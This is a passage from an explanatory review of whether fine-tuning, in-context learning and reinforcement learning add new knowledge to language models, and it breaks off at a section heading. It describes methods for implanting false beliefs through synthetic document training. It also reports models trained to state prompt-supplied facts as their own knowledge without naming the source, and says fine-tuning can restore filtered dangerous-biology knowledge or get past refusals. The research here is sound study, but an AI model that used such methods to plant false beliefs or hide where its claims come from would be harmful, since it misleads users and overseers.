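Donoway and colleagues expect the figures to fall steadily in elicitation, as Model A's do, and to rise before falling in teaching, as Model B's do. Real learning is rarely this abrupt, but they explain that the rise might occur because a new skill can have many separate parts, and a model that has seen only some of them will still fail on most new questions. If a task has 100 equally common parts, it takes about 520 random examples on average to see them all. In elicitation, the model may only need to learn which of its existing abilities to use. For example, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and one training example can settle which kind of answer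 is wanted.

Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When they first taught a model a skill related to the target task, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, the target task needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information and began to look like elicitation. This is better evidence than a comparison between an easy task and a hard one, since only the earlier training had changed. *Bits That Count* reports experiments with the same measure, in which elicitation also needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

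The small number of weights that have to change is further evidence that fine-tuning selects from what the model already has. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. The rest of what those models needed must already have been in the unchanged weights. For many ordinary tasks, then, the selection view looks right.

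The same examples can have very different effects on different models. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 brought out much of the reasoning ability of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse. The term "elicitation data" is therefore meaningful only in relation to a particular model.

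### Where the measure can mislead

The two smaller Qwen models got better at predicting the text of worked solutions they had not seen, although they solved few or no additional problems. Perhaps they learned what such solutions look like, which is much easier than learning to reason. An EDL calculated over the whole text would have counted this improvement in prediction as absorbed information.

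Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the format of an answer can look like elicitation. If every training answer begins "The answer is", a model learns those words from a few examples, and its loss drops sharply. The EDL per example then falls as the training set grows, as it would in elicitation, even if the model has barely begun to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer. That is simple for a sum or a multiple-choice question but much harder for an essay, where style and substance are mixed.

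The measure also depends on the training method, including the learning rate, so comparisons need to keep the method fixed. The measure applies to supervised fine-tuning and would need further work to cover RL, where nobody supplies the correct text in advance. A high value shows only that the model predicts new answers better, which it might do by following shallow patterns.

### Chess puzzles and unfamiliar ciphers

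The chess and cipher results that Marks and colleagues cite support opposite conclusions. For the chess result, Donoway and others (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult puzzles. The cipher result comes from work by Guo and others (2025) on encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining data.

Each test has a different weakness. A researcher can invent a cipher that no document contains, so it is fairly certain that the models did not see it in pretraining. But the models' difficulty with it shows only that the training used was not enough, and longer or better-designed training might succeed. The chess result is more informative because it is a success, but written records of chess games are common on the web, so pretraining may have given the models part of what they needed.

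Results from very small models make that explanation less likely. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, fine-tuned pretrained models with 28 million and 125 million parameters on between 1,000 and a million chess examples. The models learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems accurately, and they hallucinated less as the number of examples grew. One would expect models to need this many examples if they were learning something new, although Fauber did not measure how much information they absorbed.

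A language model may score well on chess problems without having learned to play chess well. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) examines this possibility by testing chess-trained language models for brittleness. If such a model relied mainly on memorised patterns, fine-tuning would not have taught it a general skill. That would weaken the addition view less, because patterns that the base model lacked are still new material in the weights.

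### Writing false facts into a model

Facts make a cleaner test than skills because researchers can choose facts that the pretraining corpus contradicts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world where it was true, including reasons and consequences. Another language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text, as in pretraining. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. They compared it with stating the fact in the prompt and with a technique that directly edits particular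 associations in the weights.

A model might repeat a claim without using it for anything else, so they tested "belief" in three ways. First, they checked whether the false fact affected related tasks. For the cake fact, these included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Second, they challenged the model. In one test, they told it in the prompt that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, a second language model argued against the fact over four turns. Third, they used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to see whether the false fact looked like a true statement inside the model.

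Both prompting and training on documents made models use the false facts in related tasks, but editing the weights directly mostly failed. When challenged, prompted models often gave up the claim, while most document-trained models kept it and sometimes argued back. In a separate test on six facts in Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of additional reasoning made little difference. In one case, the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

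These results help to answer the objection, from the selection side, that training only led the model to play a character who holds the false belief. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions, but when told to examine its own reasoning, it changed its answers much more than the document-trained model did. Pretending on instruction therefore does not explain the document-trained model's behaviour, though the test does not rule out a more lasting kind of role-play.

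How well a fact took depended strongly on how plausible it was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | Held under challenge, and even the strictest probe could not tell it from a true fact |
| Event before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf | Usually held, and the strictest probe missed three of the five tested |
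| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held, but the strictest probe could identify it as false |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often used in answers, but less likely to survive challenge |

The most convincing implants are not always the best evidence for addition. The original model already leaned towards many of the false versions of recent events, so training had less to change. The gravity law is more informative. After training on it, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. The model evidently kept both the new claim and the old knowledge, and the question determined which one it used.

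The strictest probe was trained to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, in a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implants. It succeeded on the subtle facts, but this does not prove that the model represents them as false. Slocum and colleagues point out that the synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe might have detected traces of that style.

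### What it costs to add a fact

False facts generally began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens, and more documents helped with the obvious falsehoods. At that rate, OLMo-2's 1.6 billion tokens of post-training would be enough to implant 320 to 1,600 such facts if the developer used them for nothing else. Facts that contradict nothing in the corpus would probably need fewer tokens. Post-training can clearly add knowledge, but it probably doesn't do so often by accident, because overturning what a model has already learned takes so much data.

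For most tests, the probability that the model gave to the false answer before this training explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well training implanted a fact. The model's prior beliefs therefore affect how easily training can add something new, much as they affect which existing character training selects, so the boundary between the two accounts is gradual.

Another result is harder for the strict selection view to explain. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and this made almost no difference. If fine-tuning worked by drawing sensible inferences from evidence, a claim from a respected institution should count for more than an anonymous one. Consistency and clear repetition of the claim mattered much more. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description answered direct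 questions roughly as well as one trained on 40,000 varied documents, but the model trained on varied documents was much better at applying the fact elsewhere.

Without precautions, models trained on an implanted fact also sometimes brought up its subject when answering distantly related questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding ordinary web pages to the training data and by putting a marker at the start of each synthetic document, so that the model could associate the subject with the marker. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether things were real or fictional. They found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, such as a river called the Ondari. Training on unfamiliar facts may also make models more likely to invent others.

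In their main experiment, Sutradhar and Roger trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in the same place. On simple questions, the original model used such a fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, in 9% of answers. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. Training had added a general tendency to treat whatever appeared in that part of the prompt as true, while the new facts themselves were never in the weights.

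This tendency went deeper than ordinary prompting but not as deep as training on the fact itself. When a user said that authoritative sources contradicted its claims, the model gave them up more readily than a model trained on them directly. Its internal activity, however, was much like that of a model recalling something true. Sutradhar and Roger examined this activity with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates it into words. When the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared often. In the trained model, they were about as rare as they were for true facts.

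Sutradhar and Roger also used RL to reward the model for using a fact without citing the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, and on some it matched per-fact training. But the reward was very close to what the tests measured, and they warn that the higher scores may not reflect deeper belief. The lens provides a partial check, since the reward did not depend on its readings.

### Taking a subject out of pretraining

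Developers can also remove a subject from the pretraining corpus and try to add it back later. Experiments that filtered out dangerous biology have generally found that fine-tuning can restore the missing knowledge, but that doing so takes far more data and computing than getting past a refusal in a model that learned the subject in pretraining. This agrees with Donoway and colleagues' finding that earlier training on a skill greatly reduces the information needed to learn a related task.

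How much fine-tuning it takes to add a subject back depends on what the filter leaves in the training data. A model trained on no virology may still have been trained on a lot of general biology and chemistry, and automatic filters miss some documents. If it takes little fine-tuning, that might mean fine-tuning is efficient or that the subject was never fully absent. Filtering also affects only the weights, so a model that lacks a subject can often still answer questions about it from a document a user pastes into the conversation.

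## The view that the conversation supplies the new material

A conversation does not change a model's weights, but the text it adds to the context window is enough to make the model write things it would otherwise almost never write. If a user mentions that her dog's name is Brigadier Toast, the name goes from practically impossible to very likely in the next reply. On this view, much of what looks new in a model's output comes from the conversation, while the model's ability to use that material comes from its weights.

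Hardly anyone doubts that language models produce content absent from their training data. Researchers disagree about how this happens, and about whether a conversation can teach a model something new or only bring out what it learned in pretraining.

### One invented word, step by step

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, includes a small test with invented words. The researchers showed the model one to five examples of other words being defined and used, then defined a new one, such as "Gigamuru", and asked for a sentence that used it. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reuses the prompts, one of which defines a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania. The whatpu has probably appeared in enough papers by now to be in most training data, so a newly invented word makes a better example.

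Suppose a user writes that a "dorvel" is the last biscuit on a plate, which everyone is too polite to take, and then asks for a sentence about a dorvel. The model's vocabulary probably has no token for the whole word, so the software splits it into pieces such as "dor" and "vel". The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which successive layers revise. Attention layers add information from earlier tokens, so by the later layers the representation of "vel" in the user's request can include information about biscuits and politeness.

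The model then writes its answer one token at a time. After "We all pretended not to notice the", thousands of nouns could follow, but the user's message makes "dor" a strong candidate. Once the model has written "dor", the earlier text makes "vel" almost certain. The finished sentence might be "We all pretended not to notice the dorvel until Aunt Ruth ate it."

The software adds this sentence to the context. If the user now asks "Was she sorry?", the model can resolve "she" to Aunt Ruth and might reply that Aunt Ruth has never regretted a dorvel. The next prediction now depends on text that includes both the dorvel, which the user supplied, and Aunt Ruth, whom the model made up one turn earlier.

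Weak models often fail to use newly defined words correctly. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters repeated one word's definition, copied the example sentence for another and wrote an unsuitable sentence for a third. Newer models do much better. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) invented ten idioms, including "to wink at Pringles", which means to indulge briefly in something frivolous. Given the definitions, the models it tested correctly interpreted new uses of all ten, such as a stressed person's need to wink at a lot more than Pringles.

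### Learning as inference about a hidden task

According to one theory, the model uses the prompt to work out which familiar task it is doing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". Xie and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches this skill because each document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a short biography, and a model that can infer the concept predicts the rest of the document better. A prompt full of examples sets off the same inference:

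P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

As with the careful and careless authors, each example shifts the odds. If each is ten times as likely under a nationality concept as under an occupation concept, two examples multiply the odds in favour of nationality by 100. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the right concept becomes the most likely one, as long as each example carries enough information to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, since few real documents jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". They also trained small models on artificial documents. These models could learn from examples in the prompt, but this ability depended on the training documents having hidden concepts.

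The proof assumes that the model encountered the right concept in pretraining. This makes the theory a version of the selection view, in which the prompt selects the concept. It can still explain the dorvel example because, although the word is new, many documents define a word and then use it. A kind of task that no document resembles would be harder to explain.

Tests of whether models learn anything new from examples have given mixed results. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. In a 2022 study, replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones did little harm to performance, which suggests that the examples mostly prompted a task the model could already do. Later work found that larger models do start to learn from switched labels. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a study in which models behaved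 much like Bayesian predictors on types of mathematical function absent from their pretraining.

Another objection is that models do not update as Bayes's rule requires. Suppose a model has seen some coin flips and gives heads a 60% chance. It then invents the next flip, adds it to the context and predicts again. A Bayesian's prediction might rise to 62% after heads and fall to 57% after tails, but it has to average 60%, because an invented flip contains no new information about the coin. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study in which language models broke this rule, known as the martingale property. If they also break it in ordinary conversation, a model's own replies could push its later answers in a consistent direction without any new information from the user. The Bayesian account still has supporters, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*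 (2025) extends it from toy problems to large, practical models.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

A rival theory compares in-context learning to a brief round of fine-tuning. In 2023, von Oswald and others showed that simplified transformers could learn to process examples in a way that matches gradient descent, the step-by-step weight adjustment used in training. *Context Collapse* (2026) discusses this work alongside the Bayesian theory. Most early results required a simplified form of attention and prompts structured as input-output pairs.

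Dherin and colleagues removed those restrictions. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into an ordinary neural network whose first step is to multiply it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the context, and let d be the change that the context makes to it. With the context, the network calculates W(a + d). The same result comes from leaving out the context and adding this matrix to W:

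ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wd, because the aᵀa terms cancel, so (W + ΔW)a equals W(a + d). If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, but only two lists of 4,096 numbers are needed to specify ΔW. Full transformers also need a second correction, and Dherin and colleagues extended the proof to cover it. In a 10-layer model, the outputs with the context matched the outputs with the altered weights to about one part in a million.

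The model never calculates ΔW, and its stored weights stay the same, as Dherin and colleagues stress. The update differs for every token the model processes, so it is unlike a fact that fine-tuning has stored in the weights. The equation also holds for an untrained network with random weights, which learns nothing useful from its context, so the equation alone can't explain why a trained model responds sensibly to the definition of a dorvel.

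Dherin and colleagues offer some further evidence that the updates amount to learning. In a model trained to fit straight-line relationships, the implied updates reduced errors in much the same way as real fine-tuning on the same examples, and pointed in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the original result to more token positions and later layers, but its tests also used simple regression. It remains unknown whether the updates resemble fine-tuning in ordinary conversation.

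### Words that take on new relationships

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) studied how context affects a model's internal representations. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid and took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour, writing down each word they passed. They then gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the grid. As the list grew, the model's representations of the words came to form a rough grid. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at naming a valid next word, in a pattern that copying earlier pairs of neighbours could not explain.

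New meanings supplied in context did not always replace the old ones. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a ring in scrambled order, the usual order still dominated the model's representations, though the new order was also present, more weakly. Even so, given enough context, the model followed the new order in its predictions.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic finding in other models and then tested whether those models could use the grid for anything else. The models continued the walk well when it was at the start of their own reply. When the same walk was in the user's message, they struggled to give a valid next word, although the grid was just as clear in their representations. They also did badly at inferring a rule such as "move two squares down" from examples, getting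 about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When Lepori and colleagues gave the Gemini models the coordinates of every word, the models solved the task almost perfectly. They could therefore infer the rule from examples, and struggled mainly to work out the grid from the walk and use it.

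The three theories are largely compatible. A model could infer the task, rearrange its representations as it does so, and thereby change its output in a way that is mathematically the same as a weight update. The dispute is over how far context can take a model beyond the tasks in its pretraining data. A language almost entirely absent from that data makes a good test.

### Learning Kalamang from one book

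Kalamang, a language with about 200 speakers in the Karas Islands of Indonesian Papua, has almost no presence online. Tanzer and others turned it into a translation test in 2023. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the materials as a linguist's grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English. The model has to translate new sentences with some or all of these materials in its context. Tanzer and others gave the same task to a person who did not speak Kalamang but could consult the same materials.

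The usual score, chrF, measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for translation into Kalamang. The best of the original models scored 45.8 and the human learner 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the entire book, later scored 59.1. Shaw and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1, which scored 17.4 with no materials and 58.2 with the grammar and the sentence pairs. The weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the context.

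The comparison with the human learner is less secure. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes the models in the same early studies as doing worse than the human, perhaps because it is referring to other measures or the other direction of translation. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) adds that each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences and that the human may have learned from the test itself.

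They mainly wanted to know which part of the book helped the model translate. They separated its example sentences and word pairs, about 18% of the text, from its explanations of the grammar, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows scores on chrF++, a version of the measure that also accounts for word order.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
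| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book in one direction and nearly as well in the other. When Aycock and colleagues laid out the example sentences more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss, the gap in translation into Kalamang shrank to 0.7 points. The explanations alone still doubled the score, but they may have helped mainly through the Kalamang words they quote rather than by teaching the model grammar. Across all the prompts, scores closely followed the share of the test vocabulary that the prompt contained.

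Results for other languages are mostly similar. *Back to School* (2024) tested 16 languages, and according to Shaw and colleagues, the model did better without the grammar's explanations in all but three cases. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) also found that grammar excerpts hardly helped with Manchu, apart from a few sentences. Shaw and colleagues had a trained linguist use a grammar and a dictionary to translate 102 English sentences into Kanuri, a language spoken in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. The linguist scored 19.3, while GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 with the dictionary and example sentences. Since the linguist did hardly better than the model, the weakness may lie partly in the grammar itself.

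Petty and colleagues found that models can translate from rules alone. They generated pairs of artificial languages, so that no training data could contain them, and gave the models all the rules and vocabulary but no translated sentences. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language needs, and was zero when the output had to be in Hebrew script with vowel marks. These results do not conflict with those of Aycock and colleagues, who used an older model and a real grammar written in prose for linguists. Models could follow explicit rules by 2025, but the rules in a grammar book are written in a form that is hard to apply.

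Aycock and colleagues also put the same material into a model's weights by fine-tuning a small translation model on the book's example sentences. The small model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. Gemini did worse when fine-tuned on the sentences than when shown them in its prompt. A reader therefore cannot tell from a Kalamang sentence alone whether its vocabulary came from the weights or the prompt.

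### Dividing the credit between user and model

Aycock and colleagues' method of removing part of the prompt to see what changes also works for a conversation. For any piece of a reply, one can compare its probability with and without the user's statement:

bits from the user = log₂ [P(text with the statement) / P(text without it)]

The table applies this to the sentence about Aunt Ruth, using made-up probabilities, and compares the conversation with one in which the user only asked for a sentence about a family tea.

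| Part of the reply | Without the definition | With the definition | Bits from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dorvel" | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 | 29 |
| "pretended" | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 | 6.6 |
| "Aunt Ruth" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0 |

The user supplied the word "dorvel", and the model added Aunt Ruth. The model also added "pretended", but the user's definition made that word more likely because it was about politeness. Much of what a model adds is similarly influenced by the user, because the model fills in whatever usually accompanies the user's premise.

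These additions can be wrong even when the model has understood the premise fairly well. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an example where a made-up token replaced the word "alligator" in a few sentences, one of which listed the animal beside capybaras and jaguars. Asked for a new sentence, one model described the creature as having "a thick, black coat" and another described it as black and furry. The context had established that it was an animal, and the models added fur, as most descriptions of unfamiliar animals would.

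Users can also leave almost all of the content to the model. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses prompts for a 20-sentence story in a new language that is identical to English except for its content words. The user supplies a rule, and the model has to invent the vocabulary and use it consistently.

The same division applies to false premises, where it matters more. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of the engineer who built a certain tunnel in 1931, but the tunnel never existed. The user has supplied the tunnel and the date. The model supplies the engineer's name, his education and a flood that delayed the work, because biographies contain such details. If the user later asks about the flood, the model's answer will probably be consistent with the biography. The result is an unplanned but fairly detailed account of a fictional engineer's life. In a long conversation, such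 additions can accumulate, and they may contribute to some users' delusions and to changes in the model's own character.

### Saved memory and retrieved documents

When a conversation ends, its text leaves the context window and the model's weights are unchanged. Many chat services carry some of the text forward by saving notes outside the model. The user may ask for a note ("remember that I'm vegetarian"), or a model may write one by summarising the conversation. At the start of a later conversation, the software puts some of the notes into the context, usually where the user doesn't see them. A detail from the earlier conversation can then turn up weeks later in a reply to a question about party food, and anyone who reads only the later conversation will find no source for it.

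A summary can also omit who said what. The note might read "User's Aunt Ruth always takes the last biscuit", although the user never mentioned an aunt. Anyone could scroll up in the first conversation and see that the model had made her up, but in the next conversation the note presents her as a fact about the user. If the model mentions her again and the software saves a new note, the record will contain two apparently separate pieces of evidence that she exists.

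Retrieval works in much the same way with documents. The software searches a collection such as the web or a company's files, often by comparing embeddings, and adds the best matches to the context before the model answers. This can supply facts from after the training cutoff, but it can just as easily pass on mistakes, including those in text that another model wrote. Readers may not be able to tell that a claim came from a document. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, the original model sometimes used a false claim from its prompt without mentioning the prompt, and fine-tuning made this far more common.

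Some methods fall between saved text and fine-tuning. Dherin and colleagues combined the temporary updates for many different inputs into one fixed change to the weights, which they call a "thought patch". In a single-layer model trained on regression, the patch had nearly the same effect on new inputs as the context. Ordinary notes and documents are much easier to undo than a change to the weights. Deleting the note about Aunt Ruth keeps her out of future conversations, unless the developer has already trained a model on the earlier conversation.

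## Whether reinforcement learning finds answers the base model could not

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model itself writes, but the model changes during training, and success on easy problems may bring harder ones within reach. So although the limit on what can be rewarded seems to support the selection view, after thousands of updates the model may write answers that its base model would not have produced in a billion attempts. To find out how often this happens, researchers sample the base model many times and check which answers it can already produce.

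### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If RL only makes rare correct answers common, it should raise pass@1 a lot but barely change pass@k when k is large. If RL adds an ability, pass@k should rise at large k too.

RL can also lower pass@k while raising pass@1. For example, on a test with two problems, the base model might solve the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After RL, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and the second in only 0.001%.

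| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

The RL-trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has practically lost the ability to solve the second problem.

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k. Every answer in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right number at least once in 1,024 attempts. Programming problems are less vulnerable to this, because a program that passes a good set of tests is unlikely to be a guess. In mathematics, someone has to read the reasoning to rule out a lucky guess.

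### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

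Guessing explains little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. Each model had solved 25 of these problems. The base model had produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them, and the RL-trained model for 23. The base model also gave high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

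*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. When the researchers sampled from the base model instead, it solved 23.5% of the problems in one attempt, 60% in four and all 29 within 64, so RL had elicited answers the base model could already produce. But the study also reports that 2,000 more steps of RL, after performance had seemed to level off, raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the scoring ignored the answer's format. Short training runs may therefore understate what RL can do.

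Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found one reason why RL can narrow a model's range. They pretrained small models on a mixture that included three sets of worked mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. One set, TinyGSM, had solutions written as short programs, and another had solutions in ordinary prose. During RL, a model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the training problems. Its accuracy rose sharply during the switch, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some prose solutions and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1.

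RL usually amplified the format that gave the most correct answers, but not always. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of a competing code format in the pretraining data, the model switched to that format and its accuracy fell, even though TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate before RL began. Which format RL amplified therefore depended partly on the pretraining data.

### Why RL stays close to the starting model

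Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that when several solutions work, RL tends towards the one nearest the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. Suppose a base model can answer a question correctly in three ways, with probabilities of 4%, 1% and 0.01%. RL samples the first way 400 times as often as the third, so it has many more chances to reinforce the first. Supervised fine-tuning has no such preference, and trains the model to answer in the third way if all the example answers do.

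A short calculation shows how much further that is. Let p₀(S) be the total probability that the base model gives to correct answers, and let p_S be the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the correct ones scaled up to fill the gap. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ p₀) = KL(q ‖ p_S) − log p₀(S)

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero when q equals p_S, so the nearest model that always succeeds is p_S, the base model with its mistakes removed. In the example, p₀(S) is 5.01%, so this model is 4.3 bits from the base. A model that always gives the first answer is 4.6 bits away, and one that always gives the third is 13.3 bits away.

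To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They rewarded only success and included no KL penalty. RL left the model's older abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning to a similar level on the new task damaged them. The KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models and 96% in a much simpler image task. In the image task, they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage comes from which answers the model learns, not from RL itself.

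This helps explain why RL so often looks like selection, but the nearest solution can still be far from the base model. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, even the nearest model that reliably succeeds is about 20 bits away in KL divergence.

### Building new skills from old ones

Yue and colleagues mostly used problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts, which left little room for RL to add anything. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a task that the starting model could not have learned in pretraining. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if func_15 reverses a string and func_16 doubles each letter, then func_16(func_15("cat")) is "ttaacc".

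Researchers first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 string functions, each separately. From then on, the model saw only the functions' names, not their definitions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems that nested one function inside another, rewarding it for the correct final string. The test problems nested functions that had not appeared in any RL problem, some of them more deeply than in training.

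| Training after the functions were learned | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, provided the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations.

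The better evidence that RL added new skills is its substantial increase in pass@k on difficult problems where the starting model's pass@k was near zero. On easier problems, RL mainly made existing successes more frequent. Average accuracy alone does not prove that RL added anything, because the model started at about 5% on three-function problems. If every problem had that success rate, 64 attempts would solve 96% of them. Yuan and colleagues use the term "reranking illusion" for the confusion that arises when a test mixes easy and hard problems, which can hide new skills behind a large number of old ones.

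*OMEGA* (2025) had found that RL on separate mathematical skills seldom helped models combine those skills, even when the models had mastered each one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training gave the models no reason to combine anything, and their results for single functions support this. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary RL.

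But training a model on problems that require combining skills is not always enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited number of elements. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if earlier supervised training had included two-part chains. Without those examples, RL did not help, although the models could do each part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers left a third of the basic skills out of RL. Restoring those skills individually did little for performance on longer chains, but restoring chains that contained them helped a great deal.

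Studies agree more about the kind of novelty involved. At least in the three described here, RL was much better at recombining methods than at inventing them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree, with smaller calculations branching into larger ones. RL-trained models solved puzzles whose trees had shapes absent from training. Pass@k does not reveal this kind of generalisation because it counts only correct answers. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that RL took models from near zero to useful performance on programming tasks, including harder versions and new combinations of skills, but that they remained near zero when a task needed an entirely different kind of solution. *OMEGA* found the same in mathematics.

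### Longer training and search

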